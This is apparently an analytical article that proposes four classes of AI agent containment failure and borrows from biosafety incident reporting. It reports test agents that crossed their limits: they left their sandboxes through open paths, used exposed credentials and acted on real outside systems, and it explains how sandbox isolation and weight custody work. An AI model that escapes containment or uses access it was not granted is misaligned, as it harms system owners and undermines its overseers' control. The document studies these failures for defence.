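# Classifying containment failures of AI agents: lessons from biosafety incident reporting

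## AI agents, sandboxes and the need for agreed categories

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that a program runs in a loop with tools so that it can act on computers over many steps. Its operators set boundaries on where the agent may act and where the model itself may be kept. Some boundaries are technical barriers, such as a network that blocks all internet traffic, and others are instructions, such as an order to leave certain machines alone. A containment failure occurs when an agent, its actions or its model crosses a boundary that the operators meant to hold.

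In July and August 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems. The press called all these events escapes, but AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that its case was not one, because it had given the agents internet access on purpose. There is no shared vocabulary for resolving this disagreement.

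### The agent, its sandbox and its weights

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, runs any commands in that text and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next command. These commands might use tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Some agents can also pass parts of a job to other agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such "multi-agent" features and says that OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing.

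An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual machines in the cloud (software that imitates a whole computer), and they restrict what code a model can run and how its actions can affect anything outside. A 2025 AISI protocol classifies isolation along three axes, which an operator can set separately. Tooling isolation withholds certain tools from the model, or the ability to run code. Host isolation stops the model from breaking out into the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's access to external systems, including the internet. In AISI's July tests, the agents worked in virtual machines that were closed off from the rest of the institute's infrastructure but had open internet access. AISI's denial that any agent tried to break out therefore refers to the part it had closed.

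Such a line is a form of outbound network access, the ability of a machine to start connections to machines elsewhere. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to allow none by default except a connection to the model's API, the interface through which a harness sends text to the model and gets its answer. Many tasks need more access. An agent that writes software may have to install packages of ready-made code from public registries, and OpenAI's test environment had an internal go-between that fetched these packages from the internet. Each such exception adds something that can fail. An open path is a way out, left by an exception or a mistaken setting, that an agent can take without defeating any barrier. Anthropic used the phrase in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) for the route its models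 took to the internet.

Instructions can also fail as boundaries, sometimes because nobody gave them. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment without forbidding anything, so if the description is wrong, the agent has been misinformed and has no instruction to stay offline.

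Once online, agents get into other systems in much the same ways as human intruders. Some use credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that identify an authorised user, which let anyone who holds them log in without exploiting a software flaw. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used publicly exposed credentials. A zero-day is a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when an intruder uses it. The difference between a zero-day and a wrong setting matters when judging a containment failure, because an operator can find a wrong setting by checking, but an intruder with a zero-day can get past even a correctly configured sandbox.

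An agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, normally stay on the developer's servers while its commands run in the sandbox or beyond it. The agent can therefore intrude on a distant company's systems without its weights leaving the developer's custody. Anyone who obtains the weights, however, can run the model on other machines, where the developer can neither monitor it nor shut it down. To guard against this, Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and OpenAI announced further access controls after its July incident.

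### Why testers switch the safety filters off

All three disclosures concerned cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explains that in a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that secret information (the "flag") is on another machine on the network, and asks it to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. The other machines normally belong to a cyber range, which is a simulation of a real network. Each attempt is an evaluation run, which Fortune (2026) describes as a single test session in a controlled environment, with a log of the model's actions for later review. Laboratories repeat these runs many thousands of times.

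In an exercise of this kind, the agent's task is to attack. A command that is correct against a simulated server would be a break-in against a real one, and the agent cannot always tell which it faces because ranges contain realistic details by design. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive attempts, and OpenAI notes that some tasks in the test behind its incident may have no known solution. However, some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

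Commercial models ship with classifiers, separate filters that read what goes into and comes out of the model and block prohibited work such as writing malware. Testers switch these off because a blocked request would hide what the model can do. AISI wants to reproduce what a capable human attacker could achieve, and it grants internet access for the same reason. Switching off the classifiers does not remove a model's safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's models in the July cases kept theirs, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. OpenAI describes its own models as running with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. Either way, the sandbox has to provide protection that the classifiers would help provide in a commercial product. Anthropic accepts that testing without the safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately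 contained".

### What a classification is for

By late September there were too many events under review to describe one by one. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events, including message boards that agents had set up, escapes from sandboxes and the hijacking of websites. Only some attempts had succeeded, some came from exercises in which testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Since the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, even a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. That total is almost useless as a measure of danger until somebody sorts the events by kind and gives the number of test runs behind each kind.

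Comparisons also depend on how laboratories sort incidents. In August, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests separately for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should not, and for misconfigurations. In the tests that ran inside its sandbox tooling, it found no escapes, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. A laboratory that counted both in one category would have published a higher number from the same transcripts.

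Most coverage has put these incidents in a single category. The Washington Post ran the headline *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). DHInsights, in *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026), counted the AISI case among four "AI escapes", contrary to AISI's own description. *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), a policy event notice from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, began with models "escaping containment" and called the Anthropic, Meta and AISI cases similar. SecureWorld, in *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026), saw "the same category of failure" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but then quoted a security executive, Collin Hogue-Spears, who said OpenAI's models had picked a lock while Anthropic's had found the door already open.

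A sandbox that an agent breaks out of needs different fixes from one that leaves access open. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it also needed explicit instructions, verification and live monitoring. It concluded from OpenAI's incident that the sandbox itself needed hardening. AISI, which had allowed internet access by design, decided that its testers must actively justify such access from now on.

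Categories can also have legal consequences. Incident reporting rules need a reporting trigger, the condition that obliges an organisation to notify an authority. A trigger works only if the organisation can tell which events meet it.

The people who rely on these categories use them for different purposes. A laboratory has to decide what to fix first and what to disclose. Evaluators such as AISI compare models from several developers, while regulators look for patterns across companies and need to know when a duty has arisen. The owner of a system that an agent has entered mainly needs to know what the agent touched and whether it took credentials that now need replacing. As these different needs would suggest, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a literature that broadly favours incident reporting but proposes systems whose designs and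 policy goals differ and even conflict.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The nearest thing to official definitions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own commentary, so that regulators in different countries would have the same points of reference. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the result. An AI incident is an event, or a chain of events, in which an AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, through a malfunction or through the way people develop or use it. The harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

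- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the law that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. They define a serious incident as one that involves death or serious harm of the listed kinds, and a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to either. Two of their clarifications are directly relevant to agents under test. Financial and reputational harm to an organisation counts as harm to property,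 and harm can count even when it arises during development, before broad deployment.

Both definitions depend on harm rather than on whether a boundary failed. If an agent escapes its sandbox, looks around the internet and stops, the escape is at most a hazard in the OECD's terms. If the agent goes on to steal a company's data, the same escape becomes part of an incident. An escape that harms nobody is a near miss in the OECD's sense, even though containment has failed completely. For anyone who studies containment, "near miss" must also cover escape attempts that the sandbox withstood.

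In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) built the definitions into a reporting format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for both voluntary and compulsory schemes. Regulators, developers, users and affected parties can all submit reports. They state the type of harm and the severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster, and may add the system's level of autonomy or an interaction between several AI systems. No criterion covers the boundary that the system crossed, so reporters can record it only as free text. The OECD's public monitor also has no category for this boundary. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models label its news events as incidents or hazards. One entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, puts cases from four developers under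 one title and one label.

### Four classes, as a proposal

There is more than one way to sort these events by how containment failed. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), written for school technology offices, divides the year's headlines into agents that exploit a hole in their containment, tests that humans misconfigured, agents that stay in the sandbox but write something that a trusted program outside it later runs, and a controlled study with decoys. These categories help buyers of AI tools see which part of the infrastructure needs attention, but they do not cover stolen weights or agents that copy themselves.

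A classification by what crosses the boundary, and what it does on the other side, can take in both. It has four classes:

- Sandbox circumvention: an agent defeats a working technical barrier around its environment.
- External resource use: an agent acts on or draws on outside systems, accounts, computing power, money or people without authorisation.
- Weight exfiltration: weights leave the developer's custody without authorisation, whether a person or the model itself takes them.
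- Self-propagation: an agent starts further running copies of itself, which can do the same.

This four-way scheme is only a proposal. Miner sorts the same summer's events differently, which is one sign that the field has not yet agreed on a standard. The scheme is modeled on the biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Those rules distinguish a worker's exposure from a release, a loss or an infection.

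## How biosafety rules classify exposures, releases and losses

Laboratory regulators distinguish exposures, releases, losses and infections because each calls for a different response. A worker who pricks a finger with a contaminated needle needs medical care even if the pathogen never leaves the room. Inspectors have to check outside the building after a leak into a drain, and the police may need to investigate a vial missing from a freezer. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom define these events differently, which affects which incidents are reported to their authorities. In biosafety texts, "agent" often means a pathogen or toxin, not an AI agent.

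### Risk groups, biosafety levels and barriers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced its guidelines for work with recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago. In the current NIH Guidelines, NIH (2024) sorts pathogens into four risk groups according to what they do to a healthy adult:

- Risk group 1 has no association with disease.
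- Risk group 2 causes disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
- Risk group 3 causes serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to prevent or treat.
- Risk group 4 is likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment available.

A biosafety level describes the laboratory rather than the pathogen. Each of the four levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4 (BL in NIH's Guidelines), combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. BSL-1 generally needs no special containment equipment. At BSL-2, staff carry out any procedure likely to throw infectious droplets into the air inside a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that filters its exhaust. At BSL-3, staff never open vessels on an open bench, they enter through two sets of doors, and the ventilation draws air into the laboratory rather than out of it. At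 BSL-4, staff shower on the way out, and live material leaves only inside two sealed containers, which pass through a disinfectant tank, a fumigation chamber or an airlock.

The risk group is the starting point for choosing a biosafety level, but the two numbers need not match. Dengue virus is in risk group 2, and a laboratory may grow it at BSL-2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals with it. Work with HIV ranges from BSL-2 for patients' blood samples to BSL-3 for industrial volumes.

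NIH also divides physical containment into primary and secondary means. The primary means are careful technique and equipment such as safety cabinets. The secondary means is the building, whose doors, airflow and filters protect people outside if something gets past the equipment. Researchers can add a biological barrier by working with a strain that survives poorly outside the laboratory. A spill on the floor beside a cabinet has crossed a primary barrier but not the secondary one, and regimes differ on whether that is a release.

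### Overt and potential exposure

Under the general rule in the NIH Guidelines, an institution has 30 days to report significant problems, violations, and significant research-related accidents and illnesses. Examples of reportable incidents in NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022) include a skin puncture with a contaminated needle, the escape of a genetically modified animal, and a spill of high-risk material outside a safety cabinet. Minor spills of low-risk material generally need no report if they stay contained and staff clean them up properly.

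Institutions must report some accidents to NIH immediately, depending on the biosafety level. At BSL-2, they must immediately report a spill or accident that results in an overt exposure. At BSL-3, they must also report one that results in a potential exposure. A table in NIH (2026) comparing current and proposed rules confirms that BSL-4 follows the same rule as BSL-3. The Guidelines have no separate rule for exposures at BSL-1, where only the general 30-day rule applies.

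The Guidelines' general definitions include "deliberate release" but not "overt exposure" or "potential exposure". In ordinary usage, an exposure is overt when contact clearly happened, as with a needlestick or a splash in the eye. It is potential when nobody can rule out contact, as when a tube breaks outside a biosafety cabinet and people nearby may have breathed in droplets.

At BSL-2, only overt exposure requires an immediate report, while at higher levels potential exposure does too. A potential exposure at BSL-2 can still count as a significant accident, which the institution must report within 30 days. Laboratories that study risk group 3 influenza viruses, such as the 1918 strain, use an enhanced form of BSL-3, where NIH requires reports of all spills and accidents, "even if relatively minor". Their health plans must provide for notifying public health authorities within 24 hours.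 Before starting work with some of these viruses, staff must also be told that a high-risk exposure will put them in isolation, at a facility chosen in advance, until tests rule out infection.

This sliding trigger makes practical sense. When a pathogen is often lethal, an institution that waits for proof of contact may not have it until the worker shows symptoms, and by then the worker may have infected others. When a pathogen rarely causes serious disease, reporting every doubtful contact would make the important reports hard to find. The weakness is that the trigger depends on the lab's biosafety level rather than on the pathogen. NIH sometimes approves work with a weakened risk group 3 pathogen at BSL-2, where a doubtful contact needs no immediate report, although the same contact with the same strain would need one at BSL-3.

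### Theft, loss and release

A second US regime covers a fixed list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health, among them anthrax, smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease virus and ricin. The law calls them select agents and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), registers and inspects the laboratories that hold them. It recognises three reportable events:

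- Theft is the unauthorised taking of a select agent.
- Loss is a failure to account for one.
- Release is an event that exposes a worker, or that lets the select agent pass outside the primary barriers of the containment area.

The definition of release covers both contact with a person and passage through a barrier, which other regimes treat separately. A bite from an infected animal can be a release even if nothing leaves the room, and so can a spill outside a safety cabinet even if it touches nobody. The program's other examples include torn or faulty protective equipment, mechanical failures, and open-bench work with a patient's sample later found to contain a select agent.

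Separate regulations cover human, animal and plant pathogens, and they define release slightly differently. In the texts on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, the human and animal rules count either occupational exposure or passage of the pathogen outside the primary barriers as a release. The plant rule counts only passage outside the barriers, presumably because a fungus that attacks crops is no danger to the person handling it.

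A laboratory must notify the program of a theft, loss or release immediately by telephone, fax or e-mail, then submit APHIS/CDC Form 3 within seven calendar days. In the first notice of a theft or loss, the laboratory must state what is missing, how much, from which room and over what period, and name the law enforcement agencies it has told or plans to tell. It must report the theft or loss even if the material is later recovered. The duty to report also applies to unregistered laboratories, such as a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample.

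Some events fit none of these categories. In 2024 the program notified the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) of two cases in which select agents were found outside registered space or were missing from an inventory, although nothing had been stolen, lost or released. Laboratories used to report such discoveries on Form 3 anyway. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an article on a workplace-training site, the two agencies plan a separate Form 6 for discoveries, because Form 3 was designed for incidents and has no questions about how an unexpected discovery happened.

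### Suspected infections and events that could have happened

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licensed laboratory to inform the government without delay if it has reason to believe that an incident has caused, or may have caused, disease. The Act has separate reporting duties for inadvertent releases and for pathogens that are stolen or otherwise missing. The Public Health Agency of Canada collects the notifications through Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, which distinguishes exposures, suspected laboratory-acquired infections and confirmed ones. The laboratory sends a follow-up report within 15 days if the pathogen is on a list of security-sensitive pathogens and within 30 days otherwise. An event can therefore enter the record as an exposure and change category as test results come in. US release reports have no such built-in sequence, although the Select Agent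 Program reviews each one afterwards.

The United Kingdom also requires employers to report some incidents in which no biological agent escaped. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 cover any accident or incident that resulted, or "could have resulted", in the release or escape of a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness. The employer must notify the authorities without delay and send a written report within ten days.

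An exposure is "potential" when nobody knows whether contact took place. The "could have" in the British category of dangerous occurrence applies even when people know that no pathogen escaped. If a worker notices a failed filter before opening any vessel, for example, everyone may know that nothing was released, but the event is still reportable because a release could have happened. A rule limited to potential exposures would not cover the failed filter, although a laboratory can learn from such a warning without anyone being harmed.

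The British wording also has a gap, because it covers only pathogens dangerous to people. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in Surrey, most probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The virus very rarely infects humans, and separate rules on animal pathogens applied to it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a common vocabulary in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020), which is guidance and creates no duty to report. An exposure is contact with a biological agent, or closeness to one, that could lead to infection or harm. An incident is an occurrence that exposes staff to a biological agent or releases one into the environment, or that could do so, whether or not harm follows. An accident is an inadvertent occurrence that causes actual harm, such as an infection or contamination of the environment.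 A laboratory-associated infection is one that a person caught, or can reasonably be assumed to have caught, through laboratory work. Under these definitions, the failed filter is an incident and a needlestick is both an incident and an exposure, but neither is an accident unless it causes actual harm.

| Regime | Events that laboratories must report | Treatment of events that only might have happened | Deadlines |
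|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines (US) | Exposures; significant accidents, illnesses and violations | Potential exposure triggers immediate notice at BSL-3 and BSL-4 only | Immediately for exposures, otherwise 30 days |
| Select agent rules (US) | Theft, loss, release | No category for near misses; a loss counts even if the material turns up | Immediately, then Form 3 within seven days |
| Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (Canada) | Incidents that caused or may have caused disease; releases; missing pathogens | Suspected infections count | Without delay, then 15 or 30 days |
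| Dangerous occurrences (UK) | Release or escape of a pathogen likely to cause severe human illness | Events that could have led to a release count | Without delay, then ten days |

### One year's record under different definitions

The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024, published in September 2025 according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, shows how much a total depends on the definition used to count it. All the figures below cover the same year and the same pathogens.

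| Definition of an incident | Count for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0 |
| Loss, as laboratories reported it | 9 |
| Release, as laboratories reported it | 273 |
| Release that exposed a worker, after the program's review | 231 |
| Release after which workers received health services | 224 |
| Release that led to illness | 0 |
| Release that led to spread outside a laboratory | 0 |

A newspaper could correctly report either 273 releases of the most dangerous pathogens in the country or no resulting illness. The nine losses also look less serious in detail. One laboratory recovered its missing material after the Select Agent Program had notified the FBI. The other eight cases were record-keeping problems, such as material that staff had used up or destroyed without updating the inventory.

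Unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of the 273 release reports. Registered laboratories, which set out to work with these pathogens, sent in the other 83. Of the 945 people who received health services, which range from symptom monitoring to antibiotics, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories. Staff in a diagnostic laboratory often handle a sample on an open bench before they know what is in it, so one patient's blood can expose several people. The total number of release reports therefore mainly measures unexpected exposures in ordinary diagnostic work, and it is a poor measure of how well high-containment laboratories contain their pathogens.

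Comparisons across years also need care. Judicial Watch's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022), a government memo that the campaign group obtained through a freedom-of-information request, lists eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts for 2018. Reported releases rose by about 40 per cent in six years, while the number of registered laboratories generally declined. More accidents, more diagnostic testing or more diligent reporting could explain the rise, and the totals do not show which.

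The list of pathogens changes too. In January 2025 the two agencies removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a long-lasting fever and that diagnostic laboratories often encounter. In 2024 these species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications that laboratories reported to CDC's half of the program. Their removal should reduce release reports in 2025 even if laboratories handle samples no more carefully.

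Exclusions from the select agent list can keep a death out of the statistics. The Federal Select Agent Program says that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since the program began in 2003. In 2009, a University of Chicago researcher died of plague caught from a weakened strain in his laboratory. The plague bacterium is a select agent, but regulators had excluded that strain because it was thought harmless to healthy people, so the program's statement is accurate despite his death.

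*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) counts infections and escapes described in the published literature and other reports. It found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, by 51 pathogens, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. That is about 14 infections and fewer than one escape a year worldwide. The US program recorded more releases in 2024 than the review found escapes in 22 years, because an exposure inside the laboratory is a release in US law but not an escape in the review. The review also includes only incidents that somebody wrote up, so its totals are a minimum. Canada avoids some of this confusion by publishing separate annual figures for exposure incidents, people exposed, and suspected and confirmed infections.

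### Incomplete inactivation

Some failures, such as incomplete inactivation, went largely uncounted because the reporting forms had no place for them. Inactivation destroys a pathogen's ability to cause harm while preserving features that researchers want to study. Staff can then move the sample to a laboratory with fewer protections. If inactivation fails, they can take a live pathogen past every barrier with the right paperwork, without any cabinet, door or filter malfunctioning.

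In June 2014, a high-containment laboratory at CDC prepared anthrax bacteria for colleagues in lower-containment laboratories, using a method that nobody had shown to kill the bacterium's spores. Staff checked for surviving bacteria but ended the check too early and sent the material on. About a week later, they noticed growth on a test plate left in the incubator. Dozens of workers might have been exposed, and CDC offered them antibiotics and vaccination. None fell ill. CDC's report called the event a "potential exposure", which describes the possible consequence for staff but not the boundary that failed, which was the decision to certify the samples as safe.

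A year later, it emerged that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent live anthrax, which its staff believed was dead, to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. A similar failure did more damage in Beijing in 2004, when nine people caught SARS and one of them died. Investigators traced the cases to a virology institute where staff had worked with virus that had not been properly inactivated.

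In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that nobody knew how often incomplete inactivation occurred. The Select Agent Program had identified ten incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found another 11 that the program had not recognised as such. The program's and NIH's reporting forms had no question about whether inactivation had failed, so each case was recorded under whatever else had happened, such as an exposure or a release. CDC, APHIS and NIH also lacked a clear and consistent definition of inactivation. Without one, the program could not tell how often inactivation failed or why, and it had little basis for advice on prevention. GAO recommended a shared definition and new forms.

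An older NIH template, which the University of Missouri–Kansas City keeps online, lists these options for the nature of the incident: personnel exposure, spill, loss of containment, loss of a transgenic animal, failure to obtain approval, failure to follow containment conditions, and "other". The April 2019 version, which Virginia Tech distributes, adds incomplete inactivation as a separate category. In 2017, new select agent rules also began requiring laboratories to validate their inactivation procedures.

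GAO found 21 cases in reports that laboratories had already filed, more than double the official figure. This count is a minimum because it includes only cases that laboratories chose to report and that auditors could recognise afterwards.

### Why laboratories do not report

People can't apply even a good definition to an exposure they don't notice. Some exposures go unnoticed because infectious droplets are invisible and the worker may never fall ill. Infections are also hard to trace to the lab when the pathogen is circulating outside it, since the worker could have caught it at home.

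Institutions also have reasons not to report. NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for an institution that breaks its Guidelines, including funding for recombinant DNA projects other than the one at fault. The Select Agent Program can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration and refer it for fines. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not tell CDC. The case became public in 2007, after a watchdog group requested the university's records. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a penalty of $1 million. A penalty this severe gives other institutions a reason to report infections, but also a reason to hide them. In 2007 GAO told Congress that regulators needed to identify and overcome the barriers to reporting so that laboratories could learn from one another's mistakes.

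Such sanctions are rare. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one laboratory for possible fines over its inventory and record-keeping. The inspectors general of the two parent departments also run confidential channels for anyone to report concerns. These have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, and one in 2024. The low numbers could mean that laboratories are well run or that few people know the channels exist.

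Splitting oversight between NIH and the Select Agent Program creates further gaps, as well as overlaps. NIH's authority comes from its funding, and its current Guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions it supports. The Select Agent Program covers any laboratory, but only for pathogens on its list. A private company that works without NIH funding on an unmodified, unlisted pathogen does not have to report a worker's infection to either. A university that modifies a listed pathogen may have to report one needlestick to NIH as an overt exposure and to the Select Agent Program as a release, so adding the two records together would count it twice.

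Responsibility is also divided within the Select Agent Program. At the end of 2024, 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered. CDC and APHIS jointly oversaw 50 of them, with one agency leading on each. Both agencies run their own laboratories that handle select agents. GAO found in a 2017 report that the program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees.

### What the United States changed in 2025 and 2026

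In May 2025, a US executive order paused federal funding for certain experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous and called for a new policy on such work. By August 2026, the government had issued a policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording could make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

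The more important change for incident reporting is a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, which NIH published on 19 August 2026 after announcing in September 2025 that it would overhaul its biosafety oversight. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set a response deadline of 19 October and a start date six months after the final policy is published. The policy would cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, in laboratory research at any institution with NIH funding. It would still not cover companies without NIH funding, although NIH encourages them to comply voluntarily.

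| | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-2 | Immediate notice of overt exposures | Notice of exposures that need treatment specific to the pathogen, beyond basic first aid |
| BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Immediate notice of overt or potential exposures | Notice of any incident |
| Any level | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days | Notice of confirmed or potential infections, of releases with potential community risk, and of compliance violations |
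| Timing of notice | Immediate or 30 days, depending on the event | Within 24 hours, with a full report within 30 days |
| Publication | On request, under freedom-of-information law | On the institution's public website |

The draft drops the terms "overt exposure" and "potential exposure" but widens the gap they created between biosafety levels. Institutions would have to report potential releases at BSL-3 and BSL-4 that involve an equipment failure, even when the backup systems worked. This would bring high-containment laboratories close to the British rule, under which an event counts because of what it could have caused.

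At BSL-2, the trigger for reporting would change from contact with a pathogen to treatment for it. An institution would report a needlestick to NIH if the worker received a drug specific to the pathogen. If no specific treatment existed, the institution might not report the needlestick unless it judged it a potential infection. This rule is easy to apply because a clinic knows what it prescribed, but it depends partly on which treatments exist, and exposure to a pathogen without one may be no less dangerous.

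Some events would also no longer be reported to NIH. The current guidance names the escape of a genetically modified animal as an example of a reportable event. Under the draft, an escape at BSL-1 or BSL-2, which NIH describes as lower risk, would normally be reported to the institution's own biosafety committee instead of to NIH. The institution would still have to publish the report on its website, as the draft requires for every incident report, and NIH would publish an annual summary of incidents so that others could follow trends. Incomplete inactivation, which became a category only after a GAO audit, is not on the draft's list of reportable incidents, so an institution would have to report it under another heading, such as a release or a potential infection.

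Public posting may make laboratories work more carefully, but it may also make them more guarded about what they report. The draft therefore adds a new national centre to which laboratories could voluntarily and confidentially report near misses and procedural problems. The centre would remove identifying details and analyse the data. NIH promises not to use these reports in enforcement or funding decisions, as long as the incident caused no release into the environment and no laboratory-acquired infection.

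## From laboratory barriers to four classes of AI containment failure

After a laboratory accident, a biosafety officer asks which barrier failed, what passed through it and who was on the other side. An investigator can ask the same questions about an AI agent, but first needs a list of the barriers meant to contain it.

### Five boundaries around an agent

An agent can have up to five boundaries around it:

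- Task scope is the set of actions that the operator has authorised for the job. An agent can leave it without leaving its own machine, for example by deleting files that it has orders to keep.
- The sandbox is the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run.
- The developer's network contains the company's other machines, such as the server that supplies software packages, and the machines of any contractor that runs the test.
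- The outside world has limits of its own, because other people's systems have logins and rules about who may use them. Permission to browse the internet does not include permission to enter those systems.
- Custody of the weights is the developer's control over where copies of the model exist and who can reach them.

The first four are nested, with task scope innermost. Custody of the weights is independent of them, because a thief can copy the weights while every agent remains in its sandbox, and an agent can intrude into other systems without its weights moving.

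Crossing a boundary is a containment failure only if the operator meant the boundary to hold, and in some tests the operator does not. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends nested containment for tests of whether an agent can escape. The sandbox sits inside a second boundary with independent controls, and a simulated outside system between the two lets evaluators watch what the agent does after it leaves the sandbox. Evaluators can then treat an escape from the sandbox as a test result unless the agent also crosses the outer boundary, which is a containment failure.

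Before a run, operators therefore need to write down which boundaries must hold, because investigators who try to reconstruct them afterwards may disagree. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three hazard-analysis methods from other industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They warn that drawing a system's boundaries takes judgement, and that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly reach different results.

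### Four definitions and four tests

Each class in the proposed scheme has a biosafety counterpart, an operational definition and a yes-or-no question for coders.

| Class | Biosafety counterpart | Operational definition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox circumvention | Failure of a primary barrier | An agent defeats a technical barrier around its environment that is switched on and correctly configured | Did the agent get past a barrier that would have stopped an ordinary request? |
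| External resource use | Release, with exposure of outsiders | An agent acts on or draws on systems, accounts, computing power, money or people beyond the developer's network, without the permission of both operator and owner | Did the agent use something outside that its operator or the owner had not allowed it to use? |
| Weight exfiltration | Loss or theft of stock | A usable copy of the weights leaves the developer's custody without authorisation, whoever moves it | Did the weights reach a person or machine that the developer had not approved to hold them? |
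| Self-propagation | Onward transmission | An agent starts, without authorisation, a further running copy of itself that can do the same | Did the agent start an unauthorised copy that could start another? |

The phrase "ordinary request" separates a defeated barrier from an open path. If a plain attempt to load a web page would have succeeded, nothing blocked the agent, so it did not circumvent anything. Credentials are a harder case, but under this test an agent that uses a key nobody issued to it has defeated the barrier, even if a careless employee left the key in plain view, because the barrier would have blocked a request without the key. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, applies similar reasoning to outside systems and holds that an agent has no authority to use a credential just because it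 is available.

An agent needs permission from both its operator and the resource's owner to use an external resource. An agent might visit a website that is open to everyone after its operator has told it to stay offline. It might also have the operator's permission to use the internet, but enter a private account without the owner's permission. Both cases count as containment failures, although the harm may be very different.

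Copying a model's weights counts as weight exfiltration only while the developer still controls access to them, so copying weights that the developer has published for anyone to download is not a containment failure. A copied fragment that nobody can run counts as an attempt.

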